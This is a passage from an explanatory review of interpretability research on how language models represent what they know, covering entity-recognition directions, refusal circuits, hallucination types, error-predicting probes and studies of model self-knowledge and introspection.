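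Suppose someone asks a small model which city the basketball player Michael Jordan was born in. Jordan was born in Brooklyn, grew up in Wilmington, North Carolina, and spent most of his career in Chicago. The table compares three possible replies with a reply about Michael Batkin, a name the model has never learned.

| Reply | Recognises the name | Recalls something about the person | True |
|---|---|---|---|
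| Jordan was born in Brooklyn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jordan was born in Wilmington | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jordan was born in Los Angeles (a guess) | Yes | No | No |
| Batkin was born in Denver (a guess) | No | No | No |

A detector of familiar names accepts all three replies about Jordan. A detector of recall rejects the Los Angeles guess but accepts Wilmington, and only a detector of truth rejects Wilmington. All three detectors get a perfect score on a test that contains only correct answers about famous people and wrong guesses about unknown ones, so a high score on such a test doesn't show that a probe detects truth.

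### Directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of name recognition in Google's Gemma 2 models, using a tool called a sparse autoencoder. A hidden state consists of thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of only a few of them:

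$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state, $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction, $d_j$ is a direction in the dictionary, $a_j(x)$ is how active that direction is, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, on the number of active directions:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a(x) \rVert_0$$

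Because few directions are active at once, people can often work out what a direction responds to by reading the texts that activate it.

The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and tested what the models could recall about each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the names in between. They then scored each direction by how much more often it was active at the end of known names than at the end of unknown ones:

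$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f_j$ is the share of names in each group that activate direction $j$. To avoid directions that worked only for films, say, they picked the one whose lowest score across the four kinds of name was highest. They found a direction for unknown names in the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

The best directions were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and the unknown-name direction on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The two directions also distinguished the film *12 Angry Men* from an invented *20 Angry Men*. On the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff, the unknown-name direction was active more often and the known-name direction less often.

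To test whether the model uses these directions, Ferrando and colleagues turned to steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden state while the model processes a question:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

The researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model refuse nearly every time, and even refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction slightly reduced refusals. For example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but made up an answer after the researchers added this direction. Altering the model's weights so that they could no longer write to the unknown-name direction greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

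The autoencoders came from the base version of Gemma, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. The chat version's refusals therefore seem to rely on a distinction the model learned in pretraining.

The directions also affected recall. When the model retrieves a fact about a person, certain attention heads (parts of the network that move information between tokens) copy attributes from the end of the name to the position where the answer will appear. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name direction, the heads attended less even to a known name. The same directions therefore appear to influence whether the model refuses and how much it retrieves.

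But the signal had only a small effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering shifted this preference only slightly.

Steering also has limits as evidence. The researchers added vectors about twice the size of the hidden state, and additions that large can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. The labels also apply to names rather than questions, so they don't separate what the model knows about Jordan from what it doesn't. If the model can give Jordan's team and height, the researchers label him as known, even if the model has never learned where he was born. The known-name direction may be just as active when the model wrongly answers Wilmington as when it correctly answers Brooklyn.

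Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for a signal that the model was about to answer wrongly. In an earlier, smaller Gemma chat model, they found a direction that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones (AUROC 0.73). In ordinary text, it responded to phrases about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". This is closer to a signal about the answer, but its accuracy is well below the best results for detecting unknown facts.

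### When declining is the default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit, or group of connected features, is active by default and leads the model to say that it lacks the information to answer. When a question mentions somebody familiar, such as Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this circuit and the model answers. The circuit stays active for an unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, so the model declines.

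The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features, or suppressed the features for unknown names or for being unable to answer, Claude fairly consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

The same failure can happen without any intervention. If Claude recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person, the known-entity features may still switch off the default, and the model makes up a plausible answer. This could also explain the Los Angeles guess, because Jordan's name is familiar whether or not the model has learned his birthplace. It explains the Wilmington reply less well, because in that case the model has something to recall but recalls the wrong thing.

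The full paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, explains how they found such circuits. They replaced parts of the network with a more interpretable version containing 30 million features, and traced how those features influenced one another on a single prompt. They then checked the result by changing features in the original model. The method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes, so they call them existence proofs. The chess example shows that familiarity can switch off refusal in Claude, but not how many of Claude's hallucinations arise this way.

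Other models may have the opposite default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions, including obscure older facts and events after its training cutoff. The model answered 235 correctly, gave wrong answers to 402 and declined 147. Every question it declined was about an event after the cutoff, so it answered every question about an older fact, however obscure.

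Kazei also searched 32,768 features from a sparse autoencoder. Several features corresponded to the wording of refusals, but none marked wrong answers in general. This suggests that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default and declines only when something triggers a refusal. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it did not answer correctly. Kazei takes this as a sign that Llama resembles Gemma and Claude, but a high refusal rate alone can't show which response is the default.

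Kazei's steering experiments also suggest that a refusal direction may control less than it seems to. Steering Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal on 30 questions it had answered wrongly made 97% of replies begin with typical refusal wording, such as "As of". But only 30% were refusals when read in full, because most went on to give an answer. Forcing the reply to begin with those words, without changing the hidden state, had the same effect.

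When Kazei pushed the model away from refusal, 77% of its former refusals became wrong answers, while 93% of its correct answers remained correct. Suppressing refusals therefore didn't uncover hidden knowledge. In this model, the direction seems to control how a reply starts, and what follows depends on whether the model has learned the fact. Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals by searching for standard phrases, so their figures could include replies that began like refusals but then answered the question.

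### The commit-abstain circuit

A model may also contain a warning signal that is too weak to stop it from answering. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions that have no definitive answer and questions about documents that lack the information needed to answer them.

The researchers measured each model's preference just before it produced its first word. They took the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest logit among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know":

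$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{answer}}(x) - z_{\text{abstain}}(x)$$

A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the model answered in its full reply 97.6% of the time. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.91, depending on the model and the dataset, so the models did carry information about whether a question was answerable. But on average, the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

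The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's parts:

$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x)$$

where $v_k$ is the contribution of one attention head or one MLP layer (a layer that processes information at each token separately), and $\kappa$ collects the remaining terms. To find the parts that mattered, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each one. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first while pushing all the gates open and then while pushing them all closed. Parts whose gates resisted the pressure made up the circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of all parts.

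Nguyen and colleagues found that the parts of the network they call commitment-promoting tended to come before those they call abstention-promoting. When a model ended up abstaining, the running total still moved towards answering until about 80% of the way through the network, then turned sharply towards abstaining. When a model answered an unanswerable question, the turn came later and was too small to prevent an answer. The researchers conclude that models answer these questions because the correction often fails to overcome a preference for answering that has already built up.

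The experiments only partly fit this account. The gates sort parts by how their contributions differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, which need not match the direction a part pushes overall. When the researchers removed the supposedly commitment-promoting parts, changes from abstaining to answering outnumbered changes the other way (31.7% against 3.4%). The margin also became much worse at separating the two kinds of question. These parts seem to help a model tell when it should answer, so "commitment-promoting" is a misleading name.

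Strengthening the late correction didn't solve the problem either, because it made the models more cautious without making them better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A moderate boost reduced the share of unanswerable questions they answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%.

Training a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's parts worked better than amplifying the circuit. The classifier was correct 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of the margin, and it cut false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. Its AUROC was also about 0.08 higher than the margin's, so a better cut-off doesn't explain all of the improvement. Adding the contributions into a single preference evidently loses some of the information in the separate parts.

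These findings concern questions that nobody could answer as asked. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, so their results don't show whether a model has any internal warning signal when it wrongly says that Jordan was born in Wilmington.

### Wrong answers that come from recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of error in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, and that the recalled answer may be true or false. In their example, a model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago can use that association to say correctly that he studied there, or incorrectly that he was born there. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may say that she was born in Portland, but it has no such association to draw on.

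The researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 12,293 sentences to complete, made from Wikidata facts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They recorded the most probable answer and graded it. To sort the wrong answers, they ran the model again but blocked attention to the tokens of the name, so that later parts of the sentence could not draw on information about the person. They then compared the probabilities for the next token with and without the block, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

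$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result is zero if blocking the name doesn't change the prediction, and grows as the prediction changes more.

Cheang and colleagues called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. The Wilmington reply would probably be associated, since without Jordan's name the model would have no reason to favour Wilmington. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. The threshold is strict because many correct answers must also fall below it, so some of the errors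 classed as unassociated may depend on the name as much as those correct answers do.

Associated hallucinations looked much like correct answers inside the model. The hidden states for the name were about as large, and information flowed from the name to the end of the sentence about as strongly. In a late layer, the hidden states in both groups varied widely, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 within each group (1 would mean that they all point the same way). The hidden states for unassociated hallucinations were more alike, at about 0.5, because less information about the particular person had reached them.

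The output probabilities showed a similar pattern. The model concentrated its probability on a few answers for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, but spread it over many for unassociated hallucinations. Methods based on output consistency also had trouble with associated hallucinations, since the model would tend to repeat the same wrong answer, as in the Sydney example.

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well detectors could separate each kind of hallucination from correct answers. They trained one probe on the hidden state at the name, one on the attention to the name, and one on the hidden state at the last token. They compared these probes with the probability of the answer and with how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The figures are AUROCs.

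| Detector | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

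For LLaMA, scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 on associated hallucinations and from 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated ones. Probes that score high on mixed questions may therefore do so mostly by detecting unassociated hallucinations, which are easier to detect. This would also explain why the probes that Aijaz and colleagues trained on obscure facts succeeded, since their models had probably never learned most of those facts.

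Part of the contrast follows from how the researchers defined the groups. They chose associated hallucinations for their strong dependence on the name, so a detector based on this dependence will have trouble identifying them. The probes could still have detected some other sign that the answer was false. The best probe did so to a small extent, with a score of 0.69, which is clearly above chance but not high enough to be reliable.

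Associated hallucinations were most common for popular subjects. In the least popular group, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated hallucinations. In the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated hallucinations made up about 1% of the errors on unpopular subjects but 29% of those on popular ones. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, they will encounter associated hallucinations, the harder kind of error, more often than in a test on obscure facts.

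The distinction also affected training. In one experiment, Cheang and colleagues taught LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. In another, they did the same with associated hallucinations. They tested each version on 200 new questions of each kind.

| Share of questions refused | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations | Correct answers |
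|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to refuse unassociated hallucinations | 28% | 82% | 29.5% |
| Trained to refuse associated hallucinations | 33% | 23.5% | not stated |

Training the model to refuse questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations worked well on new questions of that kind. But the trained model was no more likely to refuse questions that had led to associated hallucinations than questions it had originally answered correctly. Training directly on associated hallucinations raised the refusal rate for such questions to only 33%. The model apparently learned no shared feature of these errors that it could use on new questions.

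These results come from two fairly small open models completing short factual sentences. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, might detect more of these errors. The researchers also didn't test whether asking the model for its confidence would help. Cheang and colleagues' probes had to predict the error before the model produced its answer. *Inside-Out* suggests that hidden states may be more useful when a model is processing specific candidate answers, since its probe often ranked the right answer above plausible wrong ones.

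### How much hidden states add

A probe's score can also come largely from information available outside the model, such as a subject's popularity. In the detection results for LLaMA's unassociated hallucinations, the best probe scored 0.93 and page views alone scored 0.87. For associated hallucinations, the probe scored 0.69 and page views scored 0.48, no better than chance. Hidden states therefore added more for associated hallucinations, although the probe's score was much lower. Researchers need to compare a probe with the best prediction available without it to measure what it adds.

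A weaker comparison can make hidden states look more useful than they are. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for a single direction separating correct answers from wrong ones. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average hidden state for the wrong answers from the hidden state for the correct answer:

$$d_i = h(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{|W_i|} \sum_{w \in W_i} h(q_i, w)$$

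where $a_i^{+}$ is the correct answer to question $q_i$ and $W_i$ is the set of wrong ones. They averaged these differences to get a direction, and then chose whichever option's hidden state lay furthest along it.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, using the direction to choose among Gemma-2-2B's options gave the correct answer 66.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for choosing the option whose text the model assigned the highest probability. Across five small models, the largest gain on science and general knowledge questions was 32 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the gains ranged from 38 to 52 points. The paper presents these results as evidence that models encode more about correctness than their answers show.

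But the probability of an answer's text is a weak baseline, because the model scores each option without seeing the others and the probability also depends on things like how common the words are. The model might do much better if it saw all the options together and picked one by its letter. So the gains don't show that the hidden states contain anything that a better method couldn't get from the output.

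The large gains on TruthfulQA are also hard to interpret. The models' hidden states may distinguish truth from common misconceptions, or the direction may reflect differences in wording between true and false answers. A direction found on science questions did not transfer to TruthfulQA, which is evidence against a single, general signal of truth.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that a very consistent direction can track the wrong property. When they subtracted the hidden state for a question with no answer, instead of those for wrong answers, the differences were more similar across questions. But using the resulting direction to choose an option gave the right answer only 27.6% of the time for Gemma-2-2B, because the direction tracked whether any answer was present, correct or not.

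Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured the contribution of hidden states more directly. They first built the best predictor they could from the question, the text of the answer, token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers. They then added hidden states and calculated the gain:

$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S^{*} + H) - \text{AUROC}(S^{*})$$

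where $S^{*}$ is the combined baseline and $H$ stands for the hidden states. The questions were about cybersecurity. One task asked models to recall official identifiers for software weaknesses and attack techniques, and the other was multiple choice.

| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 |
| Identifiers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 |
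| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 |

On the identifier task, hidden states performed well on their own but added almost nothing to other signals. This task may understate their value. An answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist, and the same identifiers could appear in both the training and test data. For Qwen, a classifier that saw only which identifiers the model had written scored 0.9826. It could have partly memorised which identifiers were real, leaving little for any other signal to add.

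The multiple-choice task left more room for improvement, and there the hidden states alone did slightly better than the whole baseline. Llama's gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when Li and colleagues gave the baseline the model's full explanation as well as its chosen option. Some of the information that had seemed available only inside the model was therefore in its written reply. The remaining gain is still well above zero, so the hidden states contained some information that the baseline lacked.

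Kazei asked how much a model's hidden states, read before it writes anything, improve predictions of its errors over those made from the question alone. The baselines used features of the question such as its words, subject area and expected difficulty. The benchmark included obscure facts from before the training cutoff because, if all the older questions were easy and all the newer ones impossible, a probe could predict errors just from a recent year in the question.

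For Qwen3-1.7B, hidden states added little to predictions of whether an answer would be correct. The probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline on all questions and 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure ones, both within the normal variation between test runs. The hidden states helped more in distinguishing upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers, with a gain of 7.4 points.

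Hidden states improved accuracy much more for Llama 3.2 3B than for two Qwen3 models. On balanced samples from PopQA, a set of factual questions about both popular and obscure subjects, the gain over the best question-based baseline was 24.9 points for Llama, 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model. When Kazei trained a probe on Llama's hidden states for one question set and tested it on another, the probe kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome.

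The baselines in this comparison used only the question, while Li and colleagues' baselines also used the answer and its probabilities. Some of Llama's 24.9 points might therefore be recoverable from its output. Another model's hidden states might also predict the same errors, so outperforming the question-only baselines doesn't show that the information is private to Llama.

Kazei suggests that the difference between the models comes from training. Llama 3's developers tested what the model knew and trained it to refuse questions that it had answered confidently but incorrectly, while the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. That could have taught Llama to represent the limits of its knowledge more clearly. But the Llama and Qwen families differ in many other ways, so isolating the effect of this stage would require training the same model with and without it.

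## Self-knowledge or knowledge of which questions are hard

A model can predict its own success from how hard a question looks, without knowing anything about itself. Nearly every language model will fail on "Who was mayor of Ghent in 1931?", and anybody could guess that from the question. But suppose one model learned the mayor's name from a local history website and never learned who was mayor of Bruges that year. If it says it can answer the question for Ghent but not for Bruges, general difficulty doesn't explain its judgement, because the two questions look equally hard.

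### The argument for self-knowledge

The argument that models have self-knowledge rests on three premises:

1. A signal inside the model predicts whether it will answer correctly.
2. The signal is private, meaning that nobody can recover it from the question or from another model.
3. The model's own report of whether it knows the answer depends on that signal.

Probes and trained estimates such as P(IK) usually do much better than chance on new questions. This supports the claim that a predictive signal exists, so the dispute is mainly about privacy and dependence.

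A signal is private only if it predicts whether the model will answer correctly better than an outside predictor with no access to the model's states. For a fair comparison, the outside predictor needs the same record of the model's right and wrong answers, because the model may have learned everything it needs from that record. Even then, the signal is private only from people without the model's parameters, since anyone with a copy can compute the hidden states from the question. No experiment can fully establish that a signal is private, because a better outside predictor might match it.

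If researchers can change a signal without changing the question and still get the same report, the report doesn't depend on that signal. Even an accurate report may not depend on it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) describes earlier work in which a model wrote a sentence and then reported its own sampling temperature. The model generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the real setting. Another model could infer the temperature just as well from the same text.

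### Two models trained on different data

Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate self-knowledge from general difficulty by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. One had trained on four copies of a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers trained each model to estimate P(IK) on trivia questions, then looked at test questions that only one model answered correctly.

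| Test questions | Mean estimate by model A | Mean estimate by model B |
|---|---|---|
| 650 that only A answers correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that only B answers correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave the higher average P(IK) to the set of questions it could answer, though the differences were small (0.055 for A and 0.068 for B). If P(IK) measured only how hard a question is for language models in general, both models would have given the higher average to the same set.

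General difficulty therefore can't be the whole explanation, but a different model trained on one model's results might still predict them as well as that model can. One model might be better at film and the other at geography, and each could have learned this from its own results during the P(IK) training. To test this, the researchers trained each model to predict its own results and, separately, the other model's. The figures are AUROCs.

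| | Predicting A's results | Predicting B's results |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from model A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| Starting from model B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

B predicted its own results better than A did, but the two models predicted A's results equally well. Part of B's lead may only mean that B makes a better predictor. Suppose that predicting oneself adds $s$ to the score, and that starting from B adds $d$ whichever model is the target. Then

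$$s - d = 0.8633 - 0.8631 = 0.0002, \qquad s + d = 0.8717 - 0.8460 = 0.0257$$

which makes both $s$ and $d$ about 0.013. On this rough calculation, the benefit of predicting oneself is tiny compared with the 0.35 or so by which all four scores exceed chance. Kadavath and colleagues call the result mixed but encouraging. With only two models, it can't show whether a benefit this small is typical.

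### How far an outside predictor can get

On some benchmarks, a model's success is easy to predict from the question alone. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer a question correctly, using the question's embedding from a separate text encoder with 22.7 million parameters. The classifier had no access to Llama's hidden states or answers, but its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets.

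The researchers identify several shortcuts for predicting whether a model will answer correctly. A model may do well on science and badly on history, so the subject of a question helps predict the result. Random guessing gives a 50% chance of being right on a question with two options. Some answer keys are also incomplete. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that gives another correct field is marked wrong, and a predictor can learn that answers to this type of question are often marked wrong.

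To reduce the effect of subject area, Seo and colleagues split the factual questions in the ParaRel dataset so that the training and test questions came from different areas.

| ParaRel questions | Encoder that sees only the question | Probe on Llama's hidden states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject areas in training and test | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| Different subject areas | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |

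Both predictors got worse, but the probe kept more of its performance. Seo and colleagues treat the difference as a measure of self-awareness. The difference probably overstates how much information is private to Llama, because such a small encoder contains very little knowledge of the world. The encoder may lack information about which names are famous, and fame is public information that predicts success on many factual questions.

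Another large language model would be a fairer outsider. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct on MMLU, a large set of academic and professional questions. When the predictors' input included the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting both models' results. Qwen is the stronger model on MMLU (83.5% correct against 78.3%), so it is more likely to judge correctly whether a given answer is right.

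When the predictors saw only the questions, neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would have done about as well as either model. These close scores are therefore weak evidence that no such information exists, although the researchers found similar patterns with other models and without training.

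Their other main result is stronger evidence that much of the predictive information is shared across models. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, including its own, and another copy on its own record alone. The copy trained on eight models was better at judging Qwen3-8B's answers (AUROC 0.867 against 0.835). It also did better on Phi-3-mini, a model absent from its training data, than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record (0.876 against 0.853).

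The general predictor had about eight times as many training examples as each specialised one, which may explain its lead. Still, examples from other models could help only if success depends on similar things in all of them. In a version that received the question and the chosen option, removing the answering model's name lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. All these predictors received at least the chosen answer, so they were partly estimating whether it was true. That makes them closer to P(True) than to P(IK), and their results don't show whether a model has private information before it answers.

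### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons on ordinary question sets can hide private knowledge because models so often succeed and fail on the same questions. They found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. The overlap between different models' unknown facts, described earlier, reflects the same tendency.

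Gemma and Llama are either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. So a probe on Gemma's hidden states might predict Llama's success by reading a signal about Gemma's own knowledge. It could predict Llama's success as well as a probe on Llama's hidden states does, even if each model had private information about itself.

The researchers therefore looked at the questions on which two models had different results. They used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they trained a linear probe to predict its success from its own hidden state at the end of the question, before it had written anything. They trained other probes to predict the same results from the hidden states of the other two models. The gap they measured is

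$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{self}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{best external}}$$

They trained every probe on all the questions and used the disagreements only for testing. Training on disagreements alone would have spoiled the comparison, because exactly one of the two models is right on each of these questions. A probe could then learn to detect whether the other model was right and predict the opposite.

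A model's own states gave no consistent advantage on the full question sets. On the disagreements, they gave a statistically significant advantage in all nine factual comparisons (three models on three datasets), but none in mathematics. The table shows the gaps from a stricter version, which added the larger Qwen3-32B to the external candidates. The scores are averages over layers, and an asterisk marks a significant difference.

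| Model predicted | Mintaka (facts) | TriviaQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | MATH (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 | 0.034* | 0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032* | 0.018* | 0.020* | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.016 | 0.015* | 0.015* | −0.004 |

The factual gaps all have the same sign, which is good evidence that some information about success is specific to each model. But they are small, between 0.015 and 0.034, though they range from 0.030 to 0.081 at the best layers.

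The scores themselves were also low. Ashuach and colleagues report each gap as a percentage of the distance between the external probe's score and a perfect score, so we can estimate the underlying AUROCs. On TriviaQA, the probe trained on Gemma's own states scored about 0.75 on all questions but only about 0.53 on the disagreements. This probe had evidently learned mostly which questions are easy or hard for both models. Many of the disagreements may also be uncertain questions, where a small change in wording could change whether a model answers correctly, and no probe is likely to predict those well.

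Part of the gap may come from systematic errors by external probes. Suppose a probe on Gemma's states has learned to rely on signs that Gemma will succeed. These signs help predict Llama's success on most questions, but they give the wrong prediction whenever only one of the two models succeeds. The resulting gap would still be evidence of model-specific information, since Gemma's states would have to contain it, but it would exaggerate how much a probe on Llama's states captures about Llama.

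The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and appeared roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, which is consistent with a signal that arises when a model retrieves what it has learned about a name. In another test, the researchers replaced each question with a sentence listing only its names and nouns. Probes on the models' states kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets, so much of the signal seems to come from familiarity with the things mentioned.

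The difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend more on its structure, which any capable model can detect. The models also wrote out their working on these problems, and a probe that reads only the question would miss a mistake made partway through. On GSM1K, the smaller of the two mathematics sets, external probes often did better than the model's own probe, though each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions.

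These results support privacy for factual knowledge, at least in comparisons between models from different families. A model with the same architecture and training data but a different random starting point might narrow the gap. The probes also bypass the model's reports, so they can't show whether the model uses the information when someone asks if it knows the answer.

### Predicting one's own answers

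The best-known evidence that models can report private information about themselves comes from a different task. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models to predict simple properties of their own replies without writing them, such as the second character of the word they would use to continue a sentence. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B to make such predictions about itself, and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour.

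On new datasets, Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o also had an advantage in predicting itself, scoring 49.4% to Llama's 36.6%, so a lack of general ability does not explain its lower accuracy on Llama. More examples of Llama's behaviour helped GPT-4o only a little, and its accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

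A second experiment tested whether GPT-4o's predictions would change when its behaviour did. After training GPT-4o to predict itself, Binder and colleagues trained it further on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples included a request for a prediction. On questions where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If GPT-4o had been relying on fixed beliefs about itself from the first round of training, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

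Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might work out internally that it would say "Fuji" and then extract the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story, since they can't compute a whole story before writing the first word. The advantage of predicting one's own behaviour also disappeared when the task was to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would influence an answer. Llama scored 74.5% when predicting its own behaviour, and GPT-4o scored 76.5% when predicting Llama's.

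Simulating its own answer would give a model only part of what it needs to predict whether it will be right. A model may predict that it would name Sydney as the capital of Australia, but the simulation wouldn't show whether that answer is correct. Binder and colleagues propose that a model could use the probabilities of its simulated answers to state its confidence. That confidence would reflect how consistent the model's answers are, as trained confidence often did on unfamiliar subjects in Yax and colleagues' study.

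*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) objects that a self-prediction advantage need not come from introspection. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so its predictions tend to fit its own behaviour best. To show introspection, a model would have to predict itself better than it predicts a near-copy.

They tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For pairs of sentences such as a grammatical one and an ungrammatical one, they measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences. For the reported measure, they asked the model which sentence was better or whether each was acceptable. They then correlated model $A$'s reports with model $B$'s probabilities,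 for every pair of models. In simplified form, their analysis fits

$$r(\text{reported}_A, \text{direct}_B) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, \text{similarity}(A,B) + \beta_2\, \text{same}(A,B)$$

where "same" is 1 if $A$ and $B$ are one model and 0 otherwise. Introspection should make $\beta_2$ positive, because a model's reports should fit its own probabilities better than similarity alone predicts.

Song and colleagues found no such effect. A model's reports matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than similarity would explain. A second experiment, on choosing the next word of a text, gave the same result, even with nonsense sentences, which had no right answer that would lead the models to make similar choices.

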